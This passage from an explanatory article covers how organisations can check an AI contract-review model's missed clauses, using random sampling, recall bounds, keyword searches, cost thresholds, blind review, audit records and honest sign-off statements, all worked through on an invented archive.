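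These objections are strongest when a single missed clause could be very expensive. A company with 3,000 small contracts may care more about its total losses, and an error rate is useful for assessing those. The client can also partly fill the role of an opponent by examining the sample and agreeing the cut-off after seeing the results.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,500 of the 58,700 unflagged clauses, chosen at random. Each missed clause has about a 2.6% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample contains none of the 60 is

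$$\left(1 - \frac{1{,}500}{58{,}700}\right)^{60} \approx 21\%$$

About one time in five, then, the reviewer will find nothing wrong even though the model has missed 60 termination clauses.

The organisation doesn't know that the number is 60. It can use a clean sample only to rule out larger numbers. A useful shortcut is that a clean sample of *n* clauses rules out an error rate above 3/*n* with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Here that means

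$$\frac{3}{1{,}500} \times 58{,}700 \approx 117$$

missed clauses. If 117 remained, recall would be 1,140 out of 1,257, or about 91%. To rule out even a dozen missed clauses, the organisation would need a clean sample of about 13,000, which would cost $78,000.

A sample that contains missed clauses gives even less assurance about the worst case. If the reviewer found two, the best estimate would be 78 in the whole unflagged set, but there could be nearly 250, and recall could be as low as 82%.

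Lawyers sometimes choose a sample size by its margin of error. The agreed protocol in Rio Tinto used this formula:

$$n = \frac{X^2 N P(1-P)}{E^2(N-1) + X^2 P(1-P)}$$

*N* is the number of documents, *P* is the share expected to be relevant (0.5 if nobody knows), *E* is the margin of error, and *X* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With a margin of 2%, the formula gives 2,395 for a million documents and about 2,307 for the 58,700 clauses. The 2,399 documents in Da Silva Moore came from the same confidence level and margin. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on that number among lawyers who search documents for lawsuits.

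The 2% margin applies to the unflagged clauses, not the termination clauses. Two per cent of the 58,700 unflagged clauses is 1,174, almost as many as all the termination clauses in the archive. A clean sample of 2,307 would do better, putting the upper limit at about 75 missed clauses. But "plus or minus 2%" is not a measure of recall. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that vendors and commentators have "grossly exaggerated" how accurately samples can measure recall.

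The same sample result can also imply very different recall, depending on how many relevant documents the review has already found. Lilith Bat-Leah, who works for the document-review company Epiq, gives an example in ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*. Reviewers check 383 of 100,000 unread documents and find five relevant ones, which suggests that 400 to 3,000 remain. Recall is then between 91% and 99% if the review has already found 30,000 relevant documents, but between 57% and 91% if it has found only 4,000. Contract categories are usually rare, so a contract review is more like the second case.

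Organisations can also mislead themselves by sampling until they get the result they want. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a common practice called "accept on zero", in which lawyers stop if a sample is clean, meaning it contains nothing relevant, and otherwise retrain the software and sample again. Each new sample is another chance to get a clean result by luck. In the invented archive, if the retraining didn't improve the model, the organisation would have about a 51% chance of a clean sample within three tries. It should therefore record the failed samples along with the clean one.

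When a sample contains a missed clause, the reviewer should look for others like it. If the clause is a renewal term in a fees schedule, and the company used the same template for 20 contracts, checking the other 19 schedules would take much less time than reading another 1,500 random clauses.

### Searching for the missing clauses

Termination clauses tend to use the same few words, so a word search can find missed clauses much faster than random sampling. Suppose 2,000 of the unflagged clauses contain "renew", "terminate", "expire" or a variation of these words, and 50 of the 60 missed clauses are among them. Reading all 2,000 would cost $12,000:

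| | Clauses read | Cost | Missed clauses found | Cost of each one found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1,500 | $9,000 | 1.5 on average | $5,870 |
| Word search | 2,000 | $12,000 | 50 | $240 |
| Every unflagged clause | 58,700 | $352,200 | 60 | $5,870 |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every termination clause they read. A reviewer who overlooked as large a share as Onit's junior lawyers did would find about 42 of the 50, still far more than a sample would.

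A word search also misses clauses. A contract that "shall continue for successive periods of 12 months" renews automatically without using any of the words above. Peck cites a 1985 study in which experienced searchers looked through 40,000 documents about a train accident. They believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%. Contracts should be easier to search, because lawyers reuse wording and the model has already found most of the clauses. An organisation can improve its word list by checking how the 1,140 clauses it has already found describe renewal and termination.

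English court guidance quoted by Matthews says that simple keyword searches alone will often be insufficient, and suggests that parties also consider reading certain documents or categories of documents individually. The Rio Tinto protocol required each side to read in full any document that the software couldn't evaluate, such as one with no machine-readable text. In a contract archive, these would include poor scans and schedules saved as images, which models and word searches may be unable to read.

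After the word search, the reviewer can take the random sample from the 56,700 unflagged clauses that contain none of the words. If that sample of 1,500 is clean, up to about 113 missed clauses could remain, only slightly fewer than the 117 before the search, even though the search found 50 clauses. The search reduces the number of missed clauses, but the organisation still needs a large sample to show how few are left.

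### When a clause is worth reading

The comparison in Carroll Towing between the cost of a precaution and the loss it prevents also works for a single clause. Let *p* be the probability that an unflagged clause belongs to the category, *L* the loss if it does and nobody reads it, and *c* the cost of reading it. Leaving the clause unread has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, so the organisation should read it when

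$$p \times L > c \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

At $6 a clause, the threshold falls quickly as the loss grows:

| Loss if nobody reads the clause | Read the clause if its probability is above |
|---|---|
| $600 | 1% |
| $12,000 | 0.05% |
| $240,000 | 0.0025% |
| $1,200,000 | 0.0005%, or one in 200,000 |

*L* is the average loss from a missed clause, counting the many that cause no loss. If a missed renewal term has a 5% chance of costing the client $240,000, *L* is $12,000. The formula assumes that the reader will notice the clause. If readers notice 84.5% of such clauses, the threshold for a $12,000 loss rises from 0.05% to about 0.06%.

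In the invented archive, 60 of the 58,700 unflagged clauses concern termination, or about 0.1%. With *L* at $12,000, reading all 58,700 would be worthwhile, since it would cost $352,200 and prevent $720,000 of expected losses. After the word search, only ten missed clauses remain among 56,700, or about 0.02%. Reading all 56,700 would cost $340,200 and prevent $120,000 of expected losses, so the organisation should stop after the word search.

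But in practice the organisation wouldn't know that only ten remained. Its clean sample is also consistent with 113 remaining. In that case, their expected cost would be almost $1.4 million, and the organisation should keep reading. The client will bear the loss, so it should help decide how much of this uncertainty to accept.

An organisation can save money by giving each clause a probability of belonging to the category and reading only the doubtful clauses. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that about one in 100 of the clauses given a probability of 1% belongs to the category. Peck described a similar system in which lawyers, after sampling and quality control, might stop reading documents that scored below 15 out of 100, though a score of 15 doesn't mean a probability of 15%.

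To check calibration, lawyers could read 1,000 clauses to which the model assigns a probability of about 0.5%. If the model is well calibrated, about five will belong to the category. If the lawyers find 20, the true probability is nearer 2%. If missing a clause causes a $600 loss, the expected loss is then $12 per clause rather than $3. Reading a clause costs $6, so the rule would have wrongly left these clauses unread. Asking the model the same question repeatedly doesn't solve this, since it can give the same wrong answer every time.

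Very low probabilities are almost impossible to check. By the shortcut above, lawyers would need to read 600,000 clauses, ten times as many as the archive contains, and find none in the category to show that the true rate is below 0.0005%. When the possible loss is $1.2 million, no organisation of this size can show that the model's score is low enough to justify leaving a clause unread.

The organisation should therefore choose some contracts and categories for full reading without using the model's scores. It could have a lawyer read the 20 most valuable contracts from start to finish, and every clause about liability caps in the others. The finance department already knows which contracts cost $100,000 a month, so a wrong label can't affect which contracts are chosen. At 150 clauses a contract, reading the 20 contracts would cost $18,000. Reading them in full would also help the lawyer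 connect provisions in different parts of a contract, such as a liability cap and the schedule that lifts it.

### Checking the labels and the reviewers

The software should allow several labels per clause, and the routing rule should send the clause to a reader for each label. The renewal sentence in Schedule 3 would then go to finance for the fee and to a lawyer for the renewal. Related clauses should sometimes go to the same person. For example, a reader can see the problem only by comparing the confidentiality duty in clause 9 with the list of surviving clauses in clause 20. These rules don't help if the model misses the second label, so the organisation still needs the word search.

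In a blind second review, another person reads some of the clauses without seeing the model's label or the first reviewer's decision, which avoids automation bias in the second reading. In Pyrrho, the plan was for a person to check samples this way and for a senior reviewer to examine every disagreement between that person and the software. If the senior reviewer decided that an original training label was wrong, the software would reassess every document that depended on it. A contract review needs a similar rule. If the lawyers decide halfway through that a fixed end date counts as a termination clause, someone has to recheck the contracts they have already finished.

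Disagreements between reviewers are worth investigating. Peck cites one study in which human reviewers agreed about 70–75% of the time, and another that attributed only 5% of disagreements to borderline questions and most of the rest to human error. Contract lawyers may have more genuine disagreements, because a clause's meaning is often less clear than an email's relevance.

An organisation can also test whether reviewers are paying attention by putting, say, 50 clauses with wrong labels in the queue and counting how many they correct. If they correct 40, their true correction rate is probably between about 67% and 89%. The wrong labels should be plausible, such as "assignment" on a clause that also covers a change of control, because obvious mistakes would make the reviewers look better than they are. To test for missed clauses, the organisation can remove the flags from some known termination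 clauses and see whether reviewers with access to the full contract find them. It must restore the correct labels before anyone uses the results, or the test could cause a loss.

Any change in the model, instructions, categories or threshold calls for a new test. The customer may not notice some changes. Solicitors Journal warns that an administrator may switch on a new AI feature without the legal team reviewing its terms, and that the feature may use another company's model.

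The organisation should compare the old and new model versions' answers clause by clause, because Zhang and colleagues found that individual answers can change while total accuracy stays the same. The new version could miss a renewal term that the old one caught.

Finally, reviewers need the power to open the whole contract, override the software by adding or removing labels, send a clause to a specialist and refuse to sign off. Somebody must also resolve each warning before the work leaves the organisation. Opening a contract takes time, so a reviewer with a target of 30 seconds a clause will rarely do it.

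The costs below are for the invented archive, at $6 a clause:

| Practice | Error it is best at catching | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Several labels per clause | A correct label that leaves something out | $18,000 if 3,000 clauses go to a second reader |
| Word search | Missed clauses with ordinary wording | $12,000 for 2,000 clauses |
| Full reading of 20 contracts | Missed clauses with unusual wording, and exceptions elsewhere in the contract | $18,000 for 3,000 clauses |
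| Random sample of unflagged clauses | A high overall rate of missed clauses | $9,000 for 1,500 clauses |
| Blind second review of one flagged clause in ten | Wrong flags that the first reviewer confirmed | $780 for 130 clauses |
| Planted errors | Rushed or careless review | $300 for 50 clauses, plus preparation |
| Retesting after changes | Clauses that only the new version misses | $36,000 for two lawyers to label 20 contracts once, then little for each test |
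| Power to override | Labels that look right until someone reads the rest of the contract | $20 for each ten-minute check |

Apart from the overrides, these add up to about $94,000, roughly a quarter of the cost of reading every unflagged clause. A company with 20 low-value contracts would not need most of them, since a lawyer could read the contracts instead.

### The record and the signature

If a client later complains about a missed clause, the organisation will need to show what it did. A useful record for the sentence in Schedule 3 might look like this:

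| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source text | Schedule 3, full sentence, with a link to the contract |
| Model | Name, version, instructions and threshold |
| Model's label | Payment |
| Reviewer's change | Added "renewal" |
| Reason | Renews for 12 months unless the other party receives notice 90 days before the term expires |
| Action | Notice must arrive by 31 December 2026; date entered in the client's calendar |
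| Reviewer | Name, date and time |

Recording the model version and instructions lets an expert run the clause through the model again, if the supplier still offers that version. The reviewer's written reason helps show whether they understood the clause, which a tick beside "confirmed" does not. Writing a reason for all 1,300 flagged clauses would take a long time, so an organisation could require one only when a reviewer changes a label or confirms a label in a high-value category.

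A missed clause won't have an entry, because no reviewer saw it. The organisation therefore also needs to record which words it used to search the unflagged set, which clauses it sampled, who read them and what they found. The parties in Rio Tinto agreed to disclose much of this, including the software's version number, the name and qualifications of the person overseeing it, the size and results of the final sample, and the recall implied by that sample. If the sample contains no missed clauses, the implied recall is 100%, which is misleading, so a contract review should also record the range of recall consistent with the sample.

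An organisation should keep this record itself because, as Solicitors Journal points out, a supplier may shorten the time it keeps logs or charge extra for detailed ones. But the record contains confidential contract text, so the organisation has to protect it. The record may also become evidence against the organisation, for instance if it shows that a reviewer confirmed 200 clauses in ten minutes.

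Current professional guidance gives lawyers another reason to keep these records. Mills & Reeve report that the UK taskforce expects professionals to test and oversee AI systems, understand their limitations, and be open with clients about using AI. A lawyer with dated test results and a record of who read what can answer each of these points. The ABA committee's example also depends on a test, which a lawyer would have trouble proving took place without a record.

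Different people should sign for different decisions. The reviewer signs for the meaning of the clauses they read. Another named person signs for the threshold, the word list and the sample, since the reviewer may have had no control over them. The supervising lawyer signs the advice to the client and should not call the review complete. An honest statement for the invented archive would read something like this:

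> We read the 1,300 clauses that the software flagged and another 2,000 that contained words such as "renew" or "terminate". We then read a random sample of 1,500 of the remaining 56,700 clauses and found no termination clauses. Nobody has read the other 55,200 clauses, which could still include up to about 113 termination clauses.

The client could then pay another $331,200 for someone to read those clauses, pay $18,000 for someone to read its 20 most valuable contracts in full, or accept the risk.
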